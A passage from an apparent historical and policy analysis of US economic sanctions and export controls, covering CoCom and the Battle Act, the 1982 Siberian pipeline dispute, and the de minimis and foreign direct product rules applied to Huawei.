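Early's findings are compatible with Drezner's. Drezner studies what allies do when the United States seriously threatens them, while Early counts what they do under American sanctions in general, including the many times when the United States would rather avoid a dispute with an ally. Allies may yield readily to a threat they believe and still trade with the sanctioned country when they expect no punishment. Golub raises the difficulty of punishing partners in the case of the 2018 Iran sanctions. Iran's largest oil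 customers were also working with the United States on other important matters, and punishing them would have put that cooperation at risk.

### Successful threats that leave no record

For a long time, most research suggested that sanctions seldom worked. The standard dataset, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, gave a success rate of 34% for 1900–1990, and Robert Pape put it at only 5%. But the dataset consisted almost entirely of sanctions that governments had imposed. Only five of its 116 cases, including an American threat against South Korea in 1975, ended at the threat stage, and four of those five were complete successes.

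Threats that work are easy to miss. The country that gave way does not want to publicize it, and the sender may want to spare an ally the embarrassment. The documents, if there are any, are often secret. Suppose a sender makes 100 threats. In 60 cases the other country quietly gives way, and researchers discover six of these. In the other 40 the sender imposes sanctions, which everyone can see, and 10 of them work. The true success rate is 70%, but the researchers know of only 46 cases and 16 successes, so they report about 35%.

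To get round this problem, Drezner collected 195 disputes in which American law required officials to make their threats openly. All were about trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. He counted a case as a success only if the other country made a real change, such as passing and enforcing a new law.

| American demand | Cases | Success after a threat alone | Success after sanctions |
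|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Better labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

More than two-thirds of the disputes ended without sanctions. In many of the environmental cases where the United States did impose them, the other country gave way within days, apparently because it had thought the threat was a bluff. These results fit the bargaining model well, but a government may find it easier to change its fishing rules than to give up a major export market.

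*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a broader dataset of 1,412 cases, 567 of which involved only threats. It covers security as well as trade, and many kinds of pressure, including export controls and aid cuts. The country under pressure gave way at least partly in 27% of all cases, or 37.5% of those with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, the figures rise to 41% and 56%. By that definition, pressure succeeded in about 46% of the cases with threats alone, compared with 37% of those in which the sender imposed sanctions. The gap is smaller than Drezner's but in the same direction.

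*Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which uses the same data, supports another part of the formula. Threats worked much better when the threatened sanctions would cost the other country more, as a higher L implies. Threats also did better relative to sanctions already in force when there was less uncertainty between the two sides and when backing down would hurt the sender more at home.

American allies appear often in the larger dataset. Japan was the target in 5.7% of cases, South Korea in 4.1% and the European Union in 3.1%. However, Morgan and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for allies, and almost half of their cases were purely about trade. The dataset also counts each country under pressure as a separate case, so an American campaign to exempt US citizens from the International Criminal Court produced 71 cases that were hardly independent of each other.

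There is also a bias in the other direction. Drezner notes that a government may decide a threat would fail and never make it, so the threats governments do make are probably more likely to succeed than the ones they hold back. A success rate of 67% therefore does not mean that the United States would have a two-in-three chance with a threat it has so far been afraid to make.

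## Making aid conditional: CoCom and the Battle Act, 1949 to 1958

In 1949 Western Europe was rebuilding with American money and still trading with the communist countries to its east. The United States wanted to restrict that trade and could threaten to cut off the money. The following years are therefore a good test of whether allies yield to a government they depend on, though the Korean War, which began in 1950, makes the results harder to interpret.

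### A committee without a treaty

In 1948, American officials began asking West European governments to restrict exports. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988), a study based on American government records, describes the Americans' own two lists. List 1A covered items of direct military use and advanced technology, and list 1B covered items of general industrial importance. By early 1950, list 1A had 167 items and list 1B had about 300.

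Britain accepted much of list 1A. In January 1949 Siegbert (1949), an American aid official in London, reported by telegram that a British list covered 101 of the 161 items then on list 1A. Europe found a wider embargo harder to accept because it needed the trade. American officials estimated that during the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for European recovery, Western Europe would have to import $5–6 billion of goods from the East and export about as much in return. Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had overrun a few years earlier, also worried about the strategic risks of economic warfare.

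The governments also had to decide which products were strategic. *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (Førland, 1991) explains a broad definition, under which a good is strategic if the buyer needs it for its military plans and is relatively bad at making it. If the Soviet Union needs 1,000 workers to make a batch of machine tools, but only 400 to grow enough grain to pay for importing them, then importing the tools frees 600 workers to make weapons. By that reasoning very few goods are harmless, and in both world wars attempts to stop strategic exports ended in embargoes on almost everything.

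The United States, Britain and France agreed on a general approach, then negotiated in secret with the others. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, they probably never wrote the agreement down. An official American chronology, the *List of Export Control Lists* (1956), dates the first agreed embargo list to 22 November 1949 and CoCom itself to January 1950. An Anglo-French list preceded both. CoCom began with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out, so the United States had to deal with them separately.

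CoCom had no treaty, so its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) explains that this informality suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Secrecy also helped, since publicity might have forced some members to leave, either because of opposition at home or because the controls conflicted with their own laws.

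### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial goods, which were dual-use items such as jet engines and metalworking machinery. They divided these into Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell anything on List I and to sell items on List II only up to a fixed quantity. They could sell items on List III freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale.

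CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could veto adding an item to the control list or removing one. One reluctant European government could block a new control, and the United States alone could keep an existing one in place.

A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception, which allowed a single sale. If a French company wanted to sell an embargoed lathe to a Polish tractor factory, for example, it would apply to the French government. The government could then take the request to CoCom in Paris, where any other member could block it. CoCom could not enforce its decisions, so France could in theory license the sale anyway, but it would risk a quarrel with its allies and, from 1951, the loss of its American aid.

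### Congress threatens to end aid

Congress had tried to attach conditions to aid before it passed the Battle Act. The Cannon Amendment of 1950 let the administration keep aiding countries that traded with the Soviet bloc, and its use of that discretion angered senators. On 10 May 1951, in what a State Department *Circular telegram* (1951) called a "surprise move", the Senate unanimously adopted the much harsher Kem Amendment. This prohibited economic or financial aid to any country that exported war materials to the bloc, or anything else that the defense secretary certified as possibly useful for making them. The administration still found grounds for exempting several countries.

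The Battle Act replaced the Kem Amendment five months later. It was named after Laurie Battle, the Alabama congressman who chaired the hearings on it. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. Some senators wanted to remove the president's discretion altogether, and Mastanduno credits Senator John Sparkman with persuading the Senate to support the milder bill.

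The Battle Act, formally the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, required an administrator to list the goods that allies should embargo. These included arms, atomic materials, petroleum, strategic transport equipment and the most important items for making weapons. Sixty days after the administrator listed an item, the United States had to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that "knowingly permits" its shipment to the Soviet bloc. For less important goods, aid would end only if the president decided that the country was not cooperating effectively.

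The president could waive the penalty for anything except arms and atomic materials if stopping the aid "would clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". Before doing so, he had to consider the country's contribution to Western defence, the quality of its export controls and the strategic value of what it imported from the bloc. He also had to explain each waiver to six congressional committees and review it every three months.

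The penalty was the same for a small breach as for a large one. Without a waiver, a country that allowed one $100,000 shipment could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in aid. The punishment was so large that the threat was not very believable.

### How much leverage the aid gave

The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter attributes CoCom's creation and early survival to America's "enormous economic leverage". Its aid and trade figures can be used to test this claim. The chapter also reproduces estimates of the embargo list's length that the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre compiled from national lists and private interviews.

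| Year | US aid to Western Europe ($m) | Military share of aid | West European trade with Eastern Europe ($m) | Aid divided by trade | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6,276 | 0% | 1,844 | 3.4 | 86 (November) |
| 1950 | 3,856 | 1% | 1,466 | 2.6 | – |
| 1951 | 2,872 | 21% | 1,756 | 1.6 | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | 2,363 | 43% | 1,738 | 1.4 | 285 (January) |
| 1953 | 4,132 | 69% | 1,700 | 2.4 | – |
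| 1954 | 2,863 | 78% | 2,013 | 1.4 | 265 (March), 170 (August) |
| 1955 | 2,008 | 77% | 2,458 | 0.8 | – |
| 1958 | – | – | – | – | 181 (March), 118 (July) |

In 1949 American aid was worth 3.4 times Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 it was worth less than that trade.

Total trade is only a rough measure of what the embargo cost. More than half of it was imports, which an export ban endangers only if the other side retaliates or the importer can no longer earn enough to pay for them. Aid was 7.5 times as large as exports alone in 1949 and 1.8 times as large in 1955. Lost sales also overstate the real loss, as they do for ASML. For both reasons, the ratio of aid to total trade probably understates American leverage. But the figures cover only the trade that took place under the embargo, so they leave out the sales it prevented. They also don't show that some countries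 traded with the East much more than others.

Aid does not appear to have determined the length of the list. Between 1949 and January 1952 the list more than tripled, while the ratio fell by more than half. The ratio was 1.4 in 1952, when the list was at its longest, and 1.4 again in 1954, when CoCom cut the list by about a third. A delay between pressure and agreement could explain why the list was still growing in 1951. But with such a delay, the large aid payments of 1953 should have lengthened the list in the following years, and in March 1958 it was only slightly longer than in August 1954.

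The Korean War fits the dates better. Before it began in June 1950, American officials had little success persuading the allies to change their priorities. Once it began, the allies feared that the Soviet Union might attack Europe too, and the list grew quickly. The fighting ended in July 1953, and CoCom made its largest cut to the list the following summer.

The Battle Act can explain little of the growth in the list, because CoCom was already embargoing 270 items in November 1951. The administrator issued the first lists under the Act late that month, so no country could have lost aid under it before January 1952. Allies could anticipate the law, though, and the Cannon and Kem amendments had already put their aid at risk. Those amendments and the Korean War came so close together that a few counts of listed items are not enough to separate their effects. The war probably made the allies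 willing to control more, while Congress gave them another reason not to fall behind.

The 1954 cut reduced the three grades of industrial controls from 474 items to 252 in total, according to Mastanduno's figures. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions easing tensions and growing European pressure for trade among the causes. Britain had also proposed a much shorter list, and the Eisenhower administration had adopted a less restrictive policy of its own. In return for the cut, American officials persuaded the other members to enforce the remaining controls better, though nobody formally described this as an exchange.

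The United States had a practical reason to compromise. Before the cut, it controlled 113 items on its own in addition to CoCom's 474. If the allies had shortened their lists while the American one stayed long, American goods could have reached the Soviet bloc through Western Europe. To prevent this, the United States might have had to restrict exports to its allies. That prospect worried officials in Washington, so they shortened the American list.

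The item counts are approximate. Mastanduno gives 167 embargoed items after the 1954 cut, while Cupitt and McIntyre give 170. One item can also cover anything from a single instrument to a whole class of machines. These problems are too small to reverse the pattern, but a list of 285 items may not be exactly two-thirds stricter than one of 170.

### Why the United States never cut aid

The United States never ended any country's aid under the Battle Act, which Congress repealed in 1979. Allies did ship goods covered by the Act, but presidents used the waiver, and CoCom's exceptions helped them justify doing so. If the committee had approved a sale, the president could hardly treat it as a serious breach. This gave American negotiators in Paris a reason to approve some requests they disliked, because if they refused and the ally sold the goods anyway, the president would have to punish the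 ally or explain to Congress why not.

In August 1954 the administration went further and made the Battle Act's lists the same in substance as CoCom's, except for munitions. The law had been meant to make the allies accept American controls, but from then on it mostly protected controls they had already accepted, since an ally could lose aid over industrial goods only by breaking rules it had helped to set.

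The threat to cut off aid may have worked so well that the United States never had to carry it out. Some evidence suggests that the allies took the embargo seriously. They kept bringing their exception requests to CoCom in Paris, and their exports to Eastern Europe stayed between about $740 million and $790 million a year from 1951 to 1953, while the embargo list was long. Exports rose to $1.1 billion in 1955, after the list was cut. But this pattern would look much the same if the allies had restricted trade because they feared a Soviet attack.

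The other possibility is that nobody believed the threat, so that in the earlier formula L was large but p was small. In early 1950 the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercion in case talks at the highest level failed. The State Department opposed it and won the argument, according to Mastanduno. Carrying out the threat also became less attractive over time. Cutting aid would have saved money, but from 1953 more than two-thirds of the aid was military, and stopping it would have weakened the forces that were supposed to hold back the Soviet army.

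The Act may have worked by embarrassing countries. The State Department's reports on the Act listed every waiver, with the country, the goods and their value. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the listings may have deterred some sales, even of goods that only the United States embargoed. American diplomats could also point to Congress's anger without making a threat themselves.

The main evidence that the threat to cut off aid worked perfectly is that the United States did not carry it out, but the waiver explains that just as well. Stronger evidence would be cabinet papers showing that allies gave up particular sales because they feared losing aid.

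### Stricter controls on China

Before the Korean War, the United States did not want a severe embargo on China. *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, Gray's article for ChinaTalk, describes a Truman administration paper that recommended controlling only a small group of essential goods. Its drafters hoped that trade with Japan and the West would make China less dependent on the Soviet Union. They also doubted that Britain, whose support they considered essential, would agree to more.

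After China entered the Korean War, the United States banned all exports to China in December 1950, and the United Nations called for an embargo on strategic goods in May 1951. In July Britain drew up its own list for China, which the other CoCom members informally accepted. The list contained everything on CoCom's Lists I and II, most of List III and 35 more categories of goods. The restrictions on China that went beyond those on the Soviet Union became known as the China differential.

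A 1954 article in the New Statesman reported that exports to China from Britain and Hong Kong had dropped from $288 million in 1951 to $104 million in 1952. But China found other suppliers in the Soviet bloc, whose share of China's foreign trade rose from a quarter of $1.2 billion in 1950 to three-quarters of about $3 billion in 1953. The bloc's trade with China therefore grew from about $300 million to $2.25 billion, while everyone else's fell only from about $900 million to $750 million.

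The United States pushed Japan further than it pushed the Europeans. Japan had long relied on China for raw materials, and American officials put China's share at 18% of Japan's exports and 25% of its imports. In September 1952, under what Gray describes as "intense pressure" from Defense Secretary Robert Lovett, Japan secretly agreed to embargo everything on the international lists and the American security lists, plus further items to be agreed between the two countries. Acheson (1952) told American diplomats in a *Circular telegram* that only the United States, Nationalist China, Canada and South Korea would have stricter controls. Japanese officials had insisted that both governments seek similar controls from the rest of CoCom, so that Japan would not be alone in losing the trade.

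The Europeans resisted more successfully. In August 1952 the United States proposed a separate organisation for Asia. Britain, France and Canada objected, and the governments settled for a China Committee, known as ChinCom, within CoCom.

The 1954 cuts widened the differential because CoCom shortened its lists for the Soviet Union but left the restrictions on China in place. A British company could now sell many goods to the Soviet Union that it could not sell to China, and nothing physically prevented the Soviet Union from reshipping them to China.

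### Britain breaks away

By late 1955 Britain was ready to remove items from the China list without waiting for its allies. Dulles (1955), the American secretary of state, warned his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, by telegram that this would cause "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure" and much ill feeling. Dulles mentioned opinion in Congress but did not threaten to cut aid or impose any other penalty. He offered to discuss a shorter list, and Macmillan agreed to wait until the two governments met in January 1956.

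Britain and other members then made more use of exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957), a State Department official, reported in a memorandum that requests to sell embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The United States could still veto the removal of items from the list, but its veto no longer kept the list effective. Kalijarvi expected most members to keep pressing for looser controls and recommended a compromise in which members would relax some controls on China and tighten some on the Soviet bloc.

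The British government was also under pressure at home. On 1 April 1957 an MP asked the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, for any reason "other than American insistence" to keep the restrictions on trade with China (Hansard, 1957). Later that month the United States offered to ease some of them, but *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1957), reported that the Americans wanted tighter rules on exceptions in return. By then Britain relied on exceptions for much of this trade. In May the paper reported that the British considered the differential "farcical" and that the other members agreed.

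After three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Lloyd announced on 30 May that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. Goods embargoed for both would stay embargoed, but Britain would start licensing some of the others at once. Hansard records that Lloyd expected most members to follow. They did, and the committee stopped working as a separate body that year. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971.

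Britain suffered no serious penalty. A note to Macmillan's letter to Eisenhower (1957) in the State Department's records says that the president told reporters a week later that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential, although he did not want to abolish it completely. CoCom survived for another 37 years despite Dulles's prediction of a general collapse, and its members kept embargoing the goods they agreed were dangerous.

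Some American allies wanted to keep the differential. Gray cites a 1956 American intelligence estimate that South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines supported it. All four were near China, and the differential cost them less than it cost Britain or Japan. Japan was also near China but opposed the differential because it needed the trade.

### The historians' dispute about coercion

The view that the United States forced the embargo on its allies owes much to *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), by the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson. Most of the records were still secret, so Adler-Karlsson compared Western exports to the communist countries with exports to the rest of the world. The Office of Technology Assessment took the aid and trade figures in its chapter from this book, so the two are not independent evidence of coercion. The figures show how much aid the United States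 could have withdrawn, but not whether American officials threatened to withdraw it or whether European ministers feared losing it.

Milward (2002), reviewing Ian Jackson's *The Economic Cold War*, says the records show that the allies really did decide together what to embargo, with Britain playing a surprisingly important part as an intermediary. He adds that the United States needed European growth for its own security, so governments did not enforce embargoes that threatened it. Mastanduno similarly emphasises the State Department's restraint and the effect of the Korean War on European opinion.

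Førland's *Cold Economic Warfare*, which covers 1948 to 1954, gives American domestic politics a larger role. According to the publisher's summary, pressure from Congress and the Commerce Department after the Korean War broke out led CoCom to expand its lists. This is compatible with Mastanduno's argument, because Congress could push the administration to demand more from the allies even if the administration refused to punish them.

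The records support the later historians on Europe. The United States asked for far more in 1949 than it got, accepted much shorter lists in 1954 and did not punish Britain in 1957. But many of the records come from American diplomats, who had reason to describe their pressure as persuasion, and successful threats often leave no record. The records are therefore stronger evidence that the United States avoided open coercion in Europe than that its aid had no influence there. Japan's secret agreement of 1952 fits Adler-Karlsson's account much better. The American occupation had ended only that April, and Japan accepted restrictions that Britain and France did not.

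## Claiming legal control over foreign-made goods: the 1982 pipeline and Huawei's chips

The United States used the Battle Act to threaten other governments, but it can also bypass an ally's government by claiming that American law covers goods a foreign company makes with American parts or technology. It did this in 1982 to block turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline and in 2020 to block chips for Huawei. European companies defied the 1982 ban, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC obeyed the 2020 ban.

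### The Siberian pipeline and its turbine rotors

The pipeline was to carry natural gas 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoy field in Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border, and from there to Western Europe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) called it the largest East-West trade project to date and expected it to earn the Soviet Union about $5 billion a year by the early 1990s. West European governments wanted the gas so they could buy less Middle Eastern oil. They also wanted the equipment orders, because unemployment in most of their countries was at or near its highest since the 1930s. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union would spend the earnings on Western technology and could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis.

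Gas loses pressure as it moves along a pipe, so the plan included 41 compressor stations to push it on. The Soviet Union ordered 125 gas turbines to drive the compressors: 57 from Nuovo Pignone of Italy, 47 from AEG-Kanis of West Germany and 21 from John Brown of Britain. All three companies used a design by the American company General Electric (GE) and relied on GE for the rotor, the spinning part that carries the blades.

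On 29 December 1981, about two weeks after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, records that the US government refused GE a licence for $175 million of rotors and other components. The ban also covered American parts already abroad, so a European company could not legally fit a GE rotor into a turbine for the Soviet Union.

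One obvious way around this was to get the rotors from Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company whose main shareholder was state-owned. It held the only licence in Western Europe to make GE's rotors, and the Soviet Union had ordered 40 from it in November 1981. Another 20 or so GE rotors had already reached Europe. Together they would have been enough for almost half of the turbines.

Before the administration closed this gap, the State Department offered to leave existing pipeline contracts alone if the Europeans made it more expensive for the Soviet Union to borrow (Nephew 2019, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*). France also wanted American help in supporting the franc. But the Defense Department opposed any deal, and Reagan did not honour the agreement on the franc. President Mitterrand then announced that France would do no more.

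On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even if their products contained no American parts or technology. He also extended it to foreign companies, such as Alsthom, that used American technical data under licence. The ban applied to contracts that these companies had already signed. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), a formal protest from what is now the European Union, noted that the ban even covered goods "produced in plants based on such U.S. technical data". The United States later used the same idea in its rules against Huawei.

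### European governments order their companies to deliver

At first the companies began to comply, according to Nephew. In early August the CIA thought most would have obeyed the United States if their own governments had not intervened. Its assessment of the four main suppliers helps explain why some were more willing to comply than others.

| Company | Soviet order | Importance to the company | Dependence on the United States | Its government's position in early August |
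|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsthom-Atlantique (France) | 40 rotors, $60 million | Less than 3% of 1981 sales | A 20-year relationship with GE, but able to make the rotors without its help | Ordered it to deliver |
| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | Failure to deliver would cost about $250 million and bankrupt its turbine subsidiary | Bought all its turbine components from GE | Ordered it to deliver |
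| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 47 turbines, $250 million | Almost two years' sales, with a parent company close to bankruptcy | Had American business that it did not want to endanger | Claimed no power to give an order, but welcomed delivery |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 57 turbines and 19 compressor stations | Up to a year and a half of sales | Wanted to stay on good terms with GE | Promised that contracts would be honoured, but gave no order |

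The French government told its companies on 22 July to honour their contracts. In early August Britain gave similar orders to John Brown and three other companies under the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, a law that lets ministers forbid compliance with foreign trade rules.

Dresser France, a French company owned by Dresser Industries of Dallas, was in the most difficult position. Its parent told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the pipeline. The French government then used a 1959 law on requisitioning to order it to finish them, and on 26 August a ship left Le Havre with the first three.

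The United States immediately barred Dresser France and its French customer, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within a week, four senior officials had advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and the administration decided to limit them to oil and gas equipment and technology. It imposed these narrower penalties on Nuovo Pignone, on John Brown after six of its turbines left Glasgow, and in October on the German contractors AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann. They could still hurt a company like John Brown, which built its turbines from GE components, but companies deciding whether to ship could see that the penalties were getting lighter.

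Europeans also resented the exception that the United States made for its own farmers. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and on 30 July 1982, in the middle of the dispute, he authorised talks on extending the grain agreement for another year. The administration argued that the Soviet Union could buy grain elsewhere, and that paying for it used up foreign currency it might otherwise spend on technology. Europeans likewise argued that the Soviet Union could get turbines elsewhere. Martin's work on sanctions suggests that a country imposing them gains credibility by accepting heavy losses itself, but the United States had exempted its most valuable sales.

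Japan had a similar complaint. Nephew recounts that in 1981 Reagan asked the Japanese government to stop Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days after the prime minister agreed, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to make a similar sale.

On 29 September the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the controls, but only after adding a condition that the president certify that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour. A House committee later estimated that the United States had lost more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs because of the pipeline controls.

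### What the allies conceded when the ban ended

Reagan lifted both the December and the June measures on 13 November 1982. According to an American interagency paper, *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, officials had hoped to drop the retroactive parts in exchange for the allies' agreement to "broadly 'equivalent' measures", and to avoid defending the existing controls in court.

The allies agreed to less than that. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) describes joint studies on energy, credit for the Soviet Union and controls over strategic exports. The allies also agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas until the studies were finished. This was an easy promise because a weak economy had reduced demand for gas and they kept their existing contracts.

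Reagan presented the agreement as a success. In the *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), he called it a victory for the alliance and hoped for joint policies "in a matter of months". In his radio address, published by the Reagan Library (1982), he promised "stronger and more effective measures" in place of the sanctions. In a Reagan Library transcript from the same day, a reporter asked whether he had caved in and remarked that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing", but Reagan disagreed.

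The British and French foreign ministers said the United States alone had decided to end the sanctions. France denied making any bargain, although it took part in the studies. Thatcher told Parliament that Britain was "wholeheartedly committed" to the studies (Hansard, 1982). In the six months after the dispute, European companies signed $1.5 billion in contracts with the Soviet Union.

The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the studies would lead to much, but it found progress in CoCom, where the allies were accepting some tighter controls. The administration credited this progress to its own firmness, while many informed observers credited detailed technical evidence that the Soviet military was using particular Western products. Both explanations could be true, since the dispute may have made the allies more willing to look at the evidence.

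The ban probably had little effect on the gas supply. The administration predicted a delay of up to two years. The CIA expected the new pipeline to approach full volume in 1987, about a year later than without the sanctions, but thought deliveries could begin on time in 1984 through older pipelines with spare capacity. A missing turbine also mattered less because gas flow falls by a smaller proportion than compressor power. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that large Soviet projects usually ran late anyway, which made the embargo's effect hard to measure.

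Romanow and Inboden judge the policy a failure in *The Lessons of Reagan's Pipeline Crisis for Competing with China* (2022). They argue that the administration underestimated how much its allies wanted the pipeline and asked them to bear costs it would not bear itself. They credit George Shultz, who became secretary of state that summer, with dropping a dispute he could not win so that the allies would accept new American missiles in Europe, which worried the Soviet Union more than the pipeline policy did.

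### The legal argument over extraterritorial rules

An extraterritorial rule is a national law applied to what foreigners do outside the country. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British records, describes how European allies had complained about American control over re-exports since the early Cold War. The June 1982 ban went further, because it covered goods that had never been in the United States.

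The European Communities based their protest on two widely accepted grounds for state regulation. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate people and goods within its borders, but the turbines were in Europe. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own nationals abroad. However, the International Court of Justice had held in 1970 that a company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, so Dresser France was French despite its American owner. For companies whose only link to the United States was an American licence or component, the Europeans argued that goods and technology have no nationality.

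They also considered two more controversial grounds for jurisdiction. The protective principle lets a state act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security, but Reagan had imposed the ban under the foreign policy section of American export law and had not invoked national security. The effects doctrine covers conduct abroad that does direct and substantial harm at home. The Europeans thought it inconceivable that sending a turbine to Siberia would do such harm.

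The United States could answer that some foreign companies had promised in their licence contracts to follow American export rules. The Europeans objected that a private contract could not give a government powers that international law denied it. Alsthom read its own licence from GE more narrowly, telling the US government, in effect, that it had promised not to pass on the technology but remained free to sell the rotors.

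The retroactive part of the ban also raised an issue of fairness. The companies had signed contracts that were legal at the time and would have to pay damages for breaking them. The United States offered no compensation. The Europeans pointed out that the United States had let companies complete existing contracts under its earlier embargoes on grain for the Soviet Union and on trade with Iran.

They also pointed out that American law forbids US companies to join certain foreign boycotts of friendly countries. They argued that the United States had therefore already rejected the idea that one government may enlist another's companies in its foreign policy.

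Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, replied for the United States in a 1983 speech. He argued that successive administrations and Congresses had claimed authority over foreign subsidiaries and licensees when important American interests were at stake (Cogswell 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). He saw the dispute as a conflict between foreign policies and thought diplomats should settle it. He promised more consultation and proposed to exempt contracts with deliveries due within 270 days of a new control, unless an "overriding national interest" required otherwise.

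Cogswell finds the European case convincing under international law. In the same month that the ban was extended, the US Supreme Court had treated a Japanese company's subsidiary as American because it was incorporated in the United States. By that reasoning, an American company's subsidiary incorporated in France is French. American law was less clear, because Congress seems to have meant the president to have some power over companies abroad.

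A Dutch court considered the same questions on 17 September 1982, in a case reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992). Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, had refused to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union, citing the American ban. The court rejected this defence and ordered Sensor to deliver the equipment.

No American court gave a final ruling on the ban before Reagan lifted it. In May 1983 the British foreign secretary, Francis Pym, was still asking for the extraterritorial provisions to be removed from American law (Hansard, 1983). Congress gave existing contracts some protection in 1985, but the president could still apply export controls to companies abroad.

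The rules against Huawei avoid one of these objections, because the United States justified them on grounds of national security, but the others still apply. The protective principle also doesn't cover selling phone chips, because it applies only to acts that most legal systems treat as crimes, such as counterfeiting another country's money.

### The de minimis rule: counting American parts

Two modern rules determine when American export law covers a product made abroad. The simpler one, the de minimis rule, covers a product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is normally 25% for sales to China and 10% for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, but it is zero for some products.

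Suppose a European company wants to sell a machine to a Chinese chip factory for $60 million. The calculation has four steps:

1. The company adds up the American parts and software in the machine. They are worth $20 million.
2. It keeps only those that would need an American licence if someone shipped them to China by themselves. Ordinary screws and cables drop out, and $9 million of controlled content remains.
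3. It divides this by the price of the machine. $9 million out of $60 million is 15%.
4. It compares the result with the threshold. At 25%, the machine is outside the rule and the company needs no American licence. At zero, the company needs one.

At a 25% threshold, the company could use up to $15 million of controlled American content without a licence. If the threshold were zero, it would need a licence even after replacing $8.9 million of its $9 million of such content, because the remaining $100,000 would still bring the whole machine under American law. The United States has used a zero threshold for certain chipmaking tools since 2023, with exemptions for countries that have equivalent controls.

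The rule gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. After the pipeline dispute, according to Nephew, American companies found it harder to sell to European companies that feared another embargo. A zero threshold strengthens this incentive for companies that can replace every controlled part but removes it for those that cannot.

### The foreign direct product rule: tracing how a product was made

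A chip from TSMC may contain no American parts, so even a zero threshold might not cover it. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) therefore covers products based on how they were made. The United States has had a version of the rule since 1959, but until 2020 it covered a fairly narrow range of goods.

Take a phone chip that Huawei designs in China and TSMC makes in Taiwan on a Japanese silicon wafer. Its American content is zero. To apply the FDPR, a lawyer would ask:

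1. Is the buyer or destination one that the rule covers? Huawei is named in it.
2. Did the manufacturer make the chip directly from specified American technology or software? If so, the rule covers it.
3. If not, did the factory use essential equipment that was itself a product of such technology or software? TSMC etches its wafers with machines from Lam Research and inspects them with machines from KLA, both American companies. The answer is yes, and TSMC needs an American licence to sell the chip to Huawei.

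The third question makes the rule broad. "Essential equipment" includes testing equipment, so one American inspection machine on the production line can be enough. In 2020 every advanced chip factory used American equipment, so the rule covered almost every advanced chip in the world if the buyer was Huawei.

The United States has since extended this method to other buyers and products.

| Date | Buyer or destination | Foreign-made products covered |
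|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Chips made to Huawei's own designs |
| August 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Almost any chip, whoever designed it |
| October 2022 | China, Chinese supercomputers and 28 listed Chinese organisations | Advanced AI chips, and a wider range of goods for the supercomputers and listed organisations |
| December 2024 | China and certain listed chip factories | Chipmaking tools, including tools that merely contain a chip made with American technology |

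The December 2024 version can also cover a machine because of the chips inside it. A Japanese etching machine might use no American technology in its own design, but the computer that controls it contains chips. If even one of those chips was made with American equipment, the rule can cover the whole machine. Nearly all chips are made with some American equipment, so the United States is claiming control over nearly all modern chipmaking tools. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies because it considered their own controls sufficient.

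### How TSMC stopped supplying Huawei

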